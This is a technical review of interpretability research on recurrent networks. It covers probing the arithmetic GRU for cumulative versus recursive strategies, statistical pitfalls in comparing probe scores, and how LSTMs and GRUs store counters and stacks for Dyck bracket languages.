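### Later work on the arithmetic networks

Hupkes's 2020 thesis is the closest thing to a replication, although it is by the same first author. It adds 20 LSTMs, whose errors also rose slowly with length. For the GRU, it gives the same correlations and mode accuracies as the earlier papers and plots the same two expressions, so it probably reuses the earlier measurements.

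In the thesis, Hupkes also proposes that the networks use the version of the cumulative strategy that needs a stack only for subtracted brackets. This stack would stay nearly empty in left-branching expressions, which would explain why they are easy. To test this, Hupkes trained classifiers for the two quantities this version needs: whether the current symbol is within the scope of a minus, and how many brackets must still close to end that scope. The first classifier succeeded on nearly all the GRUs and LSTMs, and the second had a very low error. Other classifiers could predict whether a symbol was within the scope of several minuses at once.

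Hupkes concludes that the networks use a shortcut, counting embedded minus signs. These scores alone do not distinguish the shortcut from the original program, which stores the mode at every opening bracket. In that program, a symbol is within the scope of a minus exactly when the current mode or any stored mode is minus, and a linear classifier can detect this by adding up the minuses and applying a threshold. The shortcut also explains why left-branching expressions are easy but not why right-branching ones are hard, because neither version needs its stored modes to compute the total of a right-branching expression.

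Another test in the thesis gives better evidence that the networks track the scope themselves. Hupkes set all but one of the weights to zero in the scope classifiers for the best GRU and the best LSTM. In each network, a single hidden unit was enough to predict the scope almost perfectly, even though the full classifier gave large weights to several units. A classifier that only applies a threshold to one unit has almost nothing to compute. In the GRU's gates, however, no single value was enough. Classifiers on the gates predicted the scope much better than the mode and did very badly on the running total, which fits the idea that gates use the scope to control how the state changes.

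The 2018 article concludes that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one, which is a fair summary for this GRU on mixed expressions. The abstract applies the conclusion to "the networks", but only the scope results cover many networks. The results for the running total and the mode come from one GRU, which Hupkes and colleagues selected from 20 for its accuracy. The analysis also has no untrained baseline. Chrupała and Alishahi provided one for their own arithmetic LSTMs, but they decoded the value only from the final state, so their result does not test the running total.

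Other follow-ups use different networks. *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (2023) trains tree-structured LSTMs on the arithmetic data, but gives 0 an unusual value in 12 per cent of the training expressions. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) looks for intermediate results in networks with attention by testing whether the vectors at two operators are closer together when their sub-expressions have similar results.

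*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* uses a method, the logit lens, that would transfer easily to the GRU. Besides training probes, the study applies the language model's output matrix to its earlier layers and checks whether the intermediate result is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Without training a classifier, researchers could similarly apply the GRU's output layer after every symbol to find the answer it would give if the expression ended there. If the GRU keeps a running total in the same form throughout, these answers should follow the cumulative result.

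## When a gap in accuracy favours one algorithm over another

The main evidence that the GRU follows the cumulative strategy is a gap between two scores. From the same hidden states, linear regressors predicted the running total with a correlation of 0.95 and the recursive result with one of 0.52. The inference from this gap to an algorithm goes as follows:

1. The cumulative strategy needs the running total, and the recursive strategy needs the value so far of the innermost open bracket.
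2. If a network follows a strategy, a linear regressor can predict that strategy's variable accurately from the hidden state.
3. The regressor for the running total is much more accurate than the one for the recursive result.
4. So the network does something closer to the cumulative strategy than to the recursive one.

According to Hupkes and colleagues, high accuracy indicates that the network computes the hypothesised values, and low accuracy suggests that the hidden state does not represent them. Neither inference is certain, because a regressor can predict a variable that the network never computes, and a linear regressor can miss one that the network uses.

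Still, comparing two scores avoids some of the doubts about a single score. Both regressors have 16 parameters and receive the same states from the same expressions, so an overlap between training and test data would tend to raise both scores. The main concern is anything that affects the two targets differently.

### One target may be easier

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example. A variable $x$ takes one of ten values at random. One target is always 0, and another equals $x$ half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe given $x$ makes no errors on the constant target, although that target shares no information with $x$. It makes many errors on the second target, which shares about 1.66 bits with $x$.

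Correlation is undefined for a constant target, so it avoids this extreme case, but it still depends on how widely a target's values spread. In random nine-number expressions, the standard deviation is about 9 for the recursive result and 13 for the running total. If both were predicted with a typical error of 4, the correlation would be about 0.9 for the recursive result and 0.95 for the running total. The difference in spread therefore explains very little of the gap in the arithmetic network.

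The running total may also have an advantage because it does not jump at brackets and so is the smoother target. Hidden states tend to change gradually too, and two slowly changing signals can look related when they are not. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and paired them with unrelated records of simulated choices. A standard analysis, which treated successive trials as independent, classified 42 per cent of these neurons as representing the value of an action, although fewer than 10 per cent should have passed by chance. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later reply, accepts that both neural activity and action values tend to fluctuate slowly.

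This problem affects a test on 5,000 separate expressions much less, because the drift in one expression is unrelated to the drift in the next. A language model running over one long text is more like the neural recordings. For variables that do not depend on the animal's behaviour, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* builds its null distribution from simulated sessions with the same statistics as the real ones. The equivalent for a language model would be to pair its states with target sequences from other texts.

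Differences in difficulty are the reason to give each target its own baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale with two reference points. The floor is the $R^2$ that simple features of the input already achieve, and the ceiling is the best $R^2$ that the full input allows. The normalised score is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

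A gap in raw scores can almost disappear on this scale. Garg decoded a statistical property of genes from scGPT, a model trained on the gene activity of single cells, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes covered 57 and 52 per cent of the available distance.

For arithmetic, the highest possible score is 1 for both the recursive result and the running total, because the symbols so far determine both. The baseline is slightly higher for the recursive result. In random nine-number expressions, the current symbol alone explains about 3 per cent of the variance of the recursive result and almost none of the running total's. Correcting for this difference would widen the gap in favour of the running total.

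### One target may borrow the other's score

If two targets are correlated, a regressor can partly predict one from a state that carries only the other. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) shows this effect in probes that predict which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. Replacing words with made-up ones left the grammar intact but lowered the accuracy of one type of probe by 15.4 points, averaged over three language models. Part of the original score had therefore come from the words' meanings.

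The correlation between the two arithmetic targets follows from counting integers, since a sum of $k$ independent integers has a variance proportional to $k$. Added up over the 33 symbols of an average nine-number expression, the running total contains 153 integers and the recursive result about 80 (the exact figure depends on how one samples the bracketings). Only 41 of these contribute to the covariance, all at steps where the two results are equal. If plus and minus are equally common, the correlation is

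$$\frac{41}{\sqrt{153 \times 80}} \approx 0.37$$

If the GRU's state carried only a running total, accurate to a correlation of 0.95, the recursive regressor would therefore score about 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.35. The measured score is higher, so the state probably carried something else about the recursive result, but this could be as little as the number just read.

Partial correlation removes the borrowed part. It is the correlation between what is left of $x$ and $y$ after a linear regression of each on a third variable $z$:

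$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the check on the recursive score, $x$ is the regressor's predictions, $y$ is the true recursive result and $z$ is the true running total. In the check on the cumulative score, $y$ is the running total and $z$ is the recursive result.

The following figures are invented. Two networks each have raw scores of 0.90 for the running total and 0.72 for the recursive result, on test expressions where the two targets correlate at 0.80.

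| Correlation | Network 1 | Network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted running total with true running total | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predicted running total with true recursive result | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Predicted recursive result with true recursive result | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predicted recursive result with true running total | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Partial correlation for the running total | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Partial correlation for the recursive result | 0.00 | 0.30 |

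In network 2, for example, the partial correlation for the recursive result is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.75 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.75^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} = \frac{0.12}{0.397} \approx 0.30$$

Network 1 encodes nothing about the recursive result beyond what the running total implies, since 0.90 × 0.80 is exactly 0.72, although the raw scores suggest that both networks encode both variables, and the running total slightly better. Controlling for the overlap between the variables widens the gap from 0.18 to 0.78 in network 1 and to nearly 0.6 in network 2. Only the correlations between each prediction and the other target, which papers rarely report, distinguish the two networks.

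The squared partial correlation has a simple interpretation. Chrupała and colleagues used it, under the name coefficient of partial determination, to control for visual similarity in their speech networks:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_{z} - e_{x,z}}{e_{z}}$$

Here $e_z$ is the squared error of predicting $y$ from $z$ alone, and $e_{x,z}$ is the squared error of predicting it from $x$ and $z$ together. In network 2, predicting the recursive result from the decoded values as well as the true running total removes 0.30², or about 9 per cent, of the error left by the running total alone.

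For labels such as the mode, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a counterpart. They train one classifier on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the network's representation, and subtract the first score from the second:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{baseline, state}) - \text{score}(\text{baseline})$$

A test on ELMo used the model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave the first LSTM layer 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second 0.16. When each layer's classifier also received the word vectors, as the baseline classifier did, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers. To compare two algorithms this way, one would use the rival algorithm's variable as the baseline.

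Partial correlation removes only linear dependence, and it becomes unstable when the targets are nearly identical. When their correlation is 0.80, 36 per cent of each target's variance is independent of the other, but at 0.99 only 2 per cent is. *Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation* instead decodes modified versions of six task variables, chosen to be uncorrelated with each other but as close as possible to the originals. Accuracy fell only slightly, which is reassuring, although the original variables were only weakly correlated.

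### Scoring only where the targets differ

Removing the correlation from the test data is often better. If plus and minus are equally common, the recursive result inside a bracket that opened after an operator is added to the running total as often as it is subtracted. The two targets are then uncorrelated over these steps, so correlation with one cannot raise the score for the other. The score should include all such steps, because dropping those where the two values coincide would leave a slight negative correlation.

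Sometimes the existing test set has too few informative cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looks for signs in the hidden state that a model will answer a question correctly. On an ordinary test set, the model gets nearly all questions about events before its training cutoff right and nearly all questions about later events wrong. The study therefore adds questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and tests the classifier only on questions about events before the cutoff.

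In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied language models that reason in writing. They compared how well probes could identify the candidate answer a model was about to mention and the answer it finally chose. They tested just before the model named a wrong candidate, where the two always differ. In one model, probe accuracy was 0.966 for the next mention (chance 0.234) and 0.221 for the final answer (chance 0.186). Without this comparison, a probe's success at predicting the answer just before the model wrote it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had decided early.

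With a different model, task and type of probe, the order reversed. Probes for the final answer scored 0.628 above their baseline, and probes for the next mention scored 0.230 above theirs. Han and colleagues warn against interpreting the size of this gap, because the final answer stays constant throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing.

A gap in accuracy also needs its own estimate of uncertainty, because a significant score for one target and a non-significant score for its rival do not establish a difference between them. Many studies, for example, counted a neuron as representing an action's value if its activity was significantly related to the value of exactly one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that a neuron could instead represent the probability of choosing an action. That probability is correlated with both values, so the neuron's activity can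 be significantly related to one and narrowly miss significance for the other. Resampling whole expressions and recomputing the gap each time gives an interval for the gap.

### The rival may supply the variable

When no brackets are subtracted, a linear regressor can get the running total from a recursive network by adding up its stored results. But such a network also carries the current recursive result, so both scores should be high. This explanation therefore fits a near-tie much better than a large gap in favour of the running total. (It is a greater danger for counting programs, where one program's variables can be exact linear functions of another's.)

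Researchers can check without a network whether their test expressions distinguish two algorithms. They regress one algorithm's variable on everything the other algorithm stores, using those expressions. If the fit is nearly perfect, they need different expressions.

### A low score does not prove absence

A recursive network could in principle keep its unfinished results as a stack in a single unit. For example, the unit could store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the number 0.372. To push a new digit onto the stack, the network would divide the number by ten and put the new digit in the first decimal place. If the digits are random, the stored number has a correlation of about 0.995 with the first digit but only 0.10 with the second, so a linear regressor would miss the second digit almost completely.

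Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. They first hypothesised that each position in the sequence has its own directions in the hidden state, and then that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. Changing the state along these directions had the predicted effect in large networks but not in those with 48 or 64 units, even though the smaller networks repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

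In the small networks, the update gates closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested a third hypothesis, that all positions use the same directions, each at a different scale. Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer could not recover the sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks. A probe designed for the third hypothesis identifies one symbol and subtracts it before looking for the next, and it was 98 per cent accurate.

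The arithmetic GRU had only 15 units, so it could plausibly have stored results this way. The unfinished results deeper in the stack would then be much harder to detect than the current one, which would have the largest scale. The low score for the current recursive result is therefore harder to attribute to this kind of storage than a failure to find the unfinished results would be.

A low score can also result from how the researcher defines the labels. Garg re-examined Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. Simple features that recorded who had placed each disc, but ignored later colour changes, reached 0.80. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached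 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the simple features.

A gap in accuracy can also depend on how strongly each variable affects the state. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output two features of a string of bits: an easy one, the value of one bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Both could be decoded linearly, because the output layer was linear. But an L2 penalty shrinks a regressor's use of low-variance directions the most, so a strong penalty could create a gap between two variables that the network has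 learned equally well. The easy feature was also at least 98 per cent decodable before training, which is another reason to run the untrained baseline separately for each target.

Researchers can check whether a low score means anything by planting a signal. Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to the hidden states and refitted their probe. Accuracy was 0.975 with the signal at full strength and 0.317 at a tenth of that strength, well above the 0.221 without a planted signal. The probe could therefore detect a weak signal of this form, though perhaps not one in another form. For the arithmetic network, one could add small multiples of the recursive result to the states along a random direction and find the weakest signal that raises the score. In another experiment, some of the probes failed to train properly, and Han and colleagues rightly refused to treat this as evidence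 that the information was missing.

### Both variables, or a third algorithm

A network may encode both variables, as network 2 does in the constructed example. The gap then indicates which variable the state encodes more accurately, but not which one the network uses to produce its answer.

The comparison also ranks only the candidates that someone has thought of. For arithmetic, a useful third candidate is an algorithm that ignores the brackets. On the expression traced earlier, ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), its totals after the four numbers are 5, 3, 0 and 7, whereas the cumulative totals are 5, 3, 6 and −1. If a classifier could decode these simpler totals as accurately as the cumulative ones, there would no longer be evidence that the GRU uses the brackets.

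Another candidate comes from the smooth curves that Hupkes and colleagues observed. Write $C_t$ for the cumulative result, and let the gradual total $g_t$ move a fixed fraction $k$ of the way towards it at each symbol:

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + k\,(C_t - g_{t-1})$$

With $k = 0.5$, the total after the 5 in the same expression would be 2.5, 3.75, 4.4 and 4.7 over four symbols, instead of 5 throughout. The refined hypothesis therefore has its own target sequence. The researcher should choose $k$ on the validation set. The smoother target also needs its own untrained baseline, because smoothness alone could raise the score.

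### One network or many

Testing one network on thousands of expressions measures its gap in accuracy precisely but doesn't show whether other networks would have the same gap. Csordás and colleagues found different storage schemes in GRUs that learned the same task and differed only in size. The sample size for a claim about GRUs in general is therefore the number of networks tested rather than the number of expressions.

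The analysis takes little enough compute to repeat on all 20 arithmetic GRUs, giving one partial-correlation gap per network. If each gap were equally likely to favour either strategy, at least 15 of the 20 would favour the cumulative one only about 2 per cent of the time. The individual gaps would also show whether a few networks had learned something else, which an average could hide.

### The case for comparing scores

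*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might affect its output, and confirming them by other means such as interventions. This is a sensible rule for causal claims, but it understates the value of comparing algorithms. The cumulative strategy specifies 33 values for every nine-number expression, or 165,000 values for 5,000 expressions, and the recursive strategy specifies a different set. If a researcher fixes the test steps and the required gap in advance, either account can fail. The cumulative account did partly fail, as shown by the poor fit on right-branching expressions and the smooth curves, and both results suggest specific improvements.

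All this can be done before anyone knows how to intervene on the network, and interventions can be hard to get right. Han and colleagues tried to steer a model by changing its hidden states along a direction taken from their probe. As a check, they first applied the method at the point where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They drew no causal conclusion from the steering, but their comparison of the two decoding scores did not depend on it.

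## Counters and stacks in networks trained on nested brackets

Bracket strings keep the nesting of the arithmetic language but drop the numbers, so a network only has to track which brackets are still open. A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings over a given number of bracket types. Dyck-1 has one type and Dyck-2 has two, usually round and square. Dyck-2 matters beyond brackets because a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger implies that one can build any context-free language (one whose grammar can nest phrases inside phrases without limit) from a Dyck language by adding finite-state constraints and renaming symbols.

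### One counter or a stack

A program for Dyck-1 needs to track only one number, the stack depth. It adds 1 at an opening bracket, subtracts 1 at a closing bracket, and rejects the string if the number ever falls below zero or doesn't end at zero.

A program for Dyck-2 has to keep a stack of bracket types rather than only the depth, because a closing bracket must match the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open. After `( [` the next closing bracket must be square, and after `[ (` it must be round, although both strings leave one bracket of each type open.

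A third kind of language helps to separate the two cases. Shuffle-2 contains every interleaving of a Dyck-1 string of round brackets with a Dyck-1 string of square ones, so it includes `( [ ) ]`, which Dyck-2 does not. Two counters are enough for it. The table traces `( [ ( ) ] [ ] )`, which belongs to both languages:

| Step | Symbol | Depth | Stack | Open round, open square | Next closing bracket, Dyck-2 | Next closing bracket, Shuffle-2 |
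| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | 1, 0 | round | round |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | 1, 1 | square | either |
| 3 | `(` | 3 | `( [ (` | 2, 1 | round | either |
| 4 | `)` | 2 | `( [` | 1, 1 | square | either |
| 5 | `]` | 1 | `(` | 1, 0 | round | round |
| 6 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | 1, 1 | square | either |
| 7 | `]` | 1 | `(` | 1, 0 | round | round |
| 8 | `)` | 0 | empty | 0, 0 | none | none |

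No fixed number of such counters can replace the stack. After $n$ opening brackets in Dyck-2 there are $2^n$ possible stacks. Each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so a correct program must be in a different state for each stack. But $k$ counters that change by at most 1 per symbol can reach at most $(2n+1)^k$ combinations of values. With two counters, the stacks outnumber the combinations from $n = 9$ onwards. With more counters, this happens at a larger $n$.

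### Why LSTMs count better than GRUs

The first section noted that an LSTM's cell state can grow without limit while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues worked out what this means for counting. If an LSTM sets its input and forget gates to 1 for some cell, the update becomes

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t$$

When the input and forget gates are both 1, and the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell holds the nesting depth. Setting only the input gate to 0 leaves the count unchanged, and setting both gates to 0 resets it. Large weights push the gates and the candidate toward these values, which are the ends of their ranges, so training can find and keep them fairly easily.

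A GRU has no comparable setting, because it can add new content only by shrinking the old state. Suppose $z_t$ is always 0.9 and the candidate is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The state after one, two and three opening brackets is 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the fifty-first opening bracket adds only 0.0005. A closing bracket also doesn't undo an opening one: after two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the state is 0.071 instead of 0.1. A GRU could correct for this by making the gates and the candidate depend on the current count, but the gates and the candidate would then need precise intermediate values.

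Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$. The GRU accepted strings with one extra b for $n$ above 38, well within its training range. On a test set of mostly near misses, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87.0. When the strings also had to contain $n$ c's, the scores were 98.6 and 86.9. Plots of the LSTM showed cells whose values clearly rose and fell with the count.

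The LSTM's counters were not exact. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the cell would be off by 1. Small errors like this explain why the LSTM eventually fails.

Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, saw the same difference in networks with two units, trained on the a's and b's with $n$ up to 10. The cell state of their best LSTM moved by about 0.4 for each a and moved back for the b's, while the steps of their best GRU shrank as the count rose. Two of 20 LSTMs with additional connections from the cell state to the gates were still correct beyond $n = 100{,}000$. Ordinary LSTMs were correct up to about $n = 19$ on average and $n = 32$ at best. The GRUs averaged about 5, but the best reached 40.

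Fun and colleagues suspected that the GRU did badly because of its single update gate, so they replaced that gate with separate input and forget gates. The modified GRU did about as badly as the original. An unbounded state is therefore not enough, since training also has to find weights that use it to count.

### The same strings with different targets

Strings of a's and b's are a limited test, because the count rises once and falls once. In a Dyck-1 string it can change direction any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small networks on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-6 (with six bracket types) and Dyck-2. After every symbol, the network had to output the set of all symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every one of these sets was right. The training strings had 2 to 50 symbols. The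 table shows the median percentage of correct test strings over ten runs:

| Language | GRU, 2–50 symbols | LSTM, 2–50 symbols | GRU, 52–100 symbols | LSTM, 52–100 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 84.4 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 99.9 | 100 | 93.1 | 99.4 |
| Shuffle-6 | 99.8 | 100 | 85.1 | 98.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 25.1 | 31.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The GRUs did well on short strings, so they can count over a limited range. Random strings of up to 100 symbols rarely come near the maximum possible depth of 50.

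The comparison between Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 is especially well controlled because only the targets differed. Suzgun and colleagues generated the strings for both tasks from the same Dyck-2 grammar and used networks with four units. On short strings, the LSTM's median score was 100 per cent on Shuffle-2, which requires two counts, and 31 per cent on Dyck-2, which requires the order of the open brackets.

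Plots were enough to find the counters. In an eight-unit LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six cells each closely tracked a different one of the six depths. One unit was enough to learn Dyck-1, and two were enough for Shuffle-2. The cells are much easier to interpret here than in the arithmetic GRU, possibly because an LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, which makes it convenient to keep each count in its own cell. For the LSTM trained on Dyck-2, the plots showed complicated up-and-down patterns that matched no simple variable.

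A task can use Dyck-2 strings without requiring a stack. Suzgun and colleagues also trained a four-unit LSTM to predict only the last closing bracket of each string, and it always predicted correctly. Only one bracket is still open at that point, so counting the open brackets of each type is enough to find the answer. The same group makes this argument in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019), where recurrent networks with an added external stack learned Dyck languages with two, three and six bracket types.

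The failure of the plain LSTMs on Dyck-2 depended on their size and training. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, used the same task and the same range of lengths. They tried about 56 settings and got 99.5 per cent of short Dyck-2 strings right. They report that even LSTMs with eight units generalised to new strings of these lengths. When they followed every continuation that one of these LSTMs allowed, it generated exactly the 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of up to ten symbols (including the empty one).

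### Two studies that disagree about depth

If some LSTMs can handle Dyck-2, a diagnostic classifier should be able to show what they store. Two studies tried to decode depth this way. Bhattamishra and colleagues decoded it perfectly, but Sennhauser and Berwick could decode it only roughly. Their classifier was off by 7.04 brackets on average with 2 hidden units and by 1.34 with 50, while a usable counter has to be accurate to within half a bracket.

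| | Sennhauser and Berwick | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The LSTM's task | predict the type of a closing bracket | predict every symbol that could come next |
| Strings | 1 million, all with 100 symbols | 10,000 for training, with 2 to 50 symbols |
| What the depth classifier reads | hidden state and cell state | cell state |
| Depth classifier | one dense layer | one hidden layer of 32 units |
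| Score | average error in brackets | share of strings with the right depth at every step |
| Result | 7.04 to 1.34 | 100 per cent |

The second score is much the stricter of the two, so the measure of success does not explain the disagreement.

The LSTM's task probably explains part of it. Sennhauser and Berwick asked their network for a prediction only where the next symbol was a closing bracket, so at least one bracket was open at every prediction. The network needed the type of the innermost open bracket, which is square after both `[` and `( ( [`. It could store the types in a list, shifting them down at each opening bracket and up at each closing one, without computing the list's length.

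*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result for transformers. Removing the depth-encoding directions from the states of trained networks hardly changed the networks' accuracy on distant closing brackets.

In Bhattamishra and colleagues' task, closing brackets are not allowed when the stack is empty. Their LSTM had to detect an empty stack, and a depth counter is a convenient way to do so.

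The classifiers also differ in whether they have a hidden layer, and that difference alone could produce the whole disagreement. Suppose a network stores the entire stack in its state, with one unit per level of nesting that is 1 for an open round bracket, −1 for an open square one and 0 if the level is empty. Swapping round and square brackets throughout a string changes the state from $h$ to $-h$ but leaves the depth the same. A linear regressor predicts $w \cdot h + a$ for the first string and $-w \cdot h + a$ for the second, so its two predictions average $a$ whatever the depth. If both types are equally common, it can do no better than predict a constant. A classifier with a hidden layer can get the depth right every time by adding up the absolute values of the units.

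A score of 100 per cent from a classifier with a hidden layer therefore doesn't show that the LSTM keeps a count, because the classifier might count the open brackets itself. The LSTM could still have a stack despite the large errors of a dense layer. Neither study reports an untrained baseline, which is especially important for depth. In Sennhauser and Berwick's strings, depth also depends partly on position, because their generator became less likely to open new brackets after about two thirds of each string.

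One could find out fairly easily which difference matters by training LSTMs on both tasks with the same strings, then fitting both kinds of classifier to each trained network and to untrained copies.

### Which brackets the network keeps

Sennhauser and Berwick's more informative result concerns the types of earlier brackets. A program with a stack discards a pair of brackets once it has closed, because nothing inside it can affect a later prediction. After `[ ( ) (`, for example, the first and last symbols still matter and the middle pair does not. Sennhauser and Berwick froze an LSTM with 20 hidden units and trained a second LSTM to recover the preceding symbols from the first one's state.

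The second LSTM got the type of the fourth-to-last symbol wrong less than 1.8 per cent of the time when that symbol still mattered, and 33 per cent of the time when it no longer did. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent. The types of irrelevant symbols could not be recovered from about ten symbols back.

Both errors come from the same decoder at the same distance, so they would be similar if the state simply faded with time. Two counters could not explain the low error either, because they don't record the order of the open brackets. The result is good evidence that the LSTM keeps open brackets and drops closed ones, as a stack does. A possible weakness is that the intervening symbols differ systematically between the two cases, and the decoder might have used them. An LSTM trained on the same strings with Shuffle-2 targets would be a useful comparison, because that task doesn't require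 keeping the order.

Sennhauser and Berwick nevertheless conclude that their LSTMs did not learn the rules of the language, because the networks generalised poorly. They trained LSTMs with 10 hidden units on brackets whose partners were at only half of the possible distances, such as 2, 6 and 10 symbols. The error was 5.4 times as high on the distances left out as on those in training. When they instead left out every second level of nesting, it was 5.9 times as high. These results do count against a clean stack, which would work the same way at every distance.

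Failure on deeper strings is weaker evidence, because a stack with a limited number of places also fails once it is full. Bhattamishra and colleagues separated depth from length by limiting the depth to 10 in both training and test strings. All their training strings had at most 50 symbols. These are the percentages of Dyck-2 strings that LSTMs got right:

| Depth of the strings | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 102–150 symbols |
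| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 99.5 | 75.1 | not tested |
| At most 10 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |

Each figure is an average over the five best settings, so a typical LSTM would do less well. Still, when depth was limited, the networks had little trouble with strings up to three times as long as any in training. In a separate experiment with training depths of up to 15, accuracy fell gradually as the test strings got deeper, so depth seems to be the main limit for these networks.

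Bhattamishra and colleagues also report that linear classifiers could recover the ten innermost open brackets, even on strings of 52 to 150 symbols. But they trained these classifiers together with the LSTM. The LSTM's loss was

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \tfrac{1}{20} L_{\text{stack}}$$

where $L_{\text{next}}$ measures the errors in predicting the next symbols and $L_{\text{stack}}$ the errors of the ten classifiers. Training thus directly rewarded the LSTM for making its stack readable. The experiment shows that an LSTM can learn to keep a readable stack and extend it to longer strings. Whether predicting the next symbol is enough to produce one remains open, because answering that requires classifiers fitted to a frozen network.

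### How much memory bounded nesting needs

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, proved how many hidden units a stack of limited depth requires. They write Dyck-$(k,m)$ for the language with $k$ bracket types and at most $m$ open brackets. One could give every possible stack its own hidden unit, but there are about $k^m$ stacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead divide the LSTM's cell state into $m$ slots, one for each open bracket. Here are the first five steps of the string traced earlier, with three slots:

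| Step | Symbol | Cell state, slots 1 to 3 | Hidden state, slots 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `(` | round, empty, empty | round, empty, empty |
| 2 | `[` | round, square, empty | empty, square, empty |
| 3 | `(` | round, square, round | empty, empty, round |
| 4 | `)` | round, square, empty | empty, square, empty |
| 5 | `]` | round, empty, empty | round, empty, empty |

The output gate passes only the innermost open bracket to the hidden state. The gates at the next step can therefore locate the top of the stack from the one filled slot in the hidden state. At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only the slot after the top one, and the forget gate keeps everything else. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot.

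If each slot has one unit per bracket type, the LSTM needs $mk$ units. A binary code for the types is shorter, but the output layer is linear and could confuse a code such as 01 with 11, which has a 1 in the same place. Hewitt and colleagues add the reversed code, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. Every code then contains the same number of ones and overlaps most with itself. With a few more units to avoid problems of numerical precision, the total is

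$$3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$$

An SRN needs twice as many units as an LSTM because it has no gates and has to prepare one copy of the stack for an opening bracket and another for a closing one. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, the LSTM needs 150 units, while a network with one unit for each possible stack would need about $10^{15}$.

No method can do much better, because the network has to distinguish at least $k^m$ stacks, and $d$ units with $p$ bits each have only $2^{dp}$ possible states. So $d$ must be at least $m \log_2 k / p$. For a fixed number of bracket types, the memory required is proportional to the depth. Sennhauser and Berwick found that the number of units their trained LSTMs needed grew exponentially with depth. The proof suggests that this was a shortcoming of what those networks learned, rather than a limit of LSTMs.

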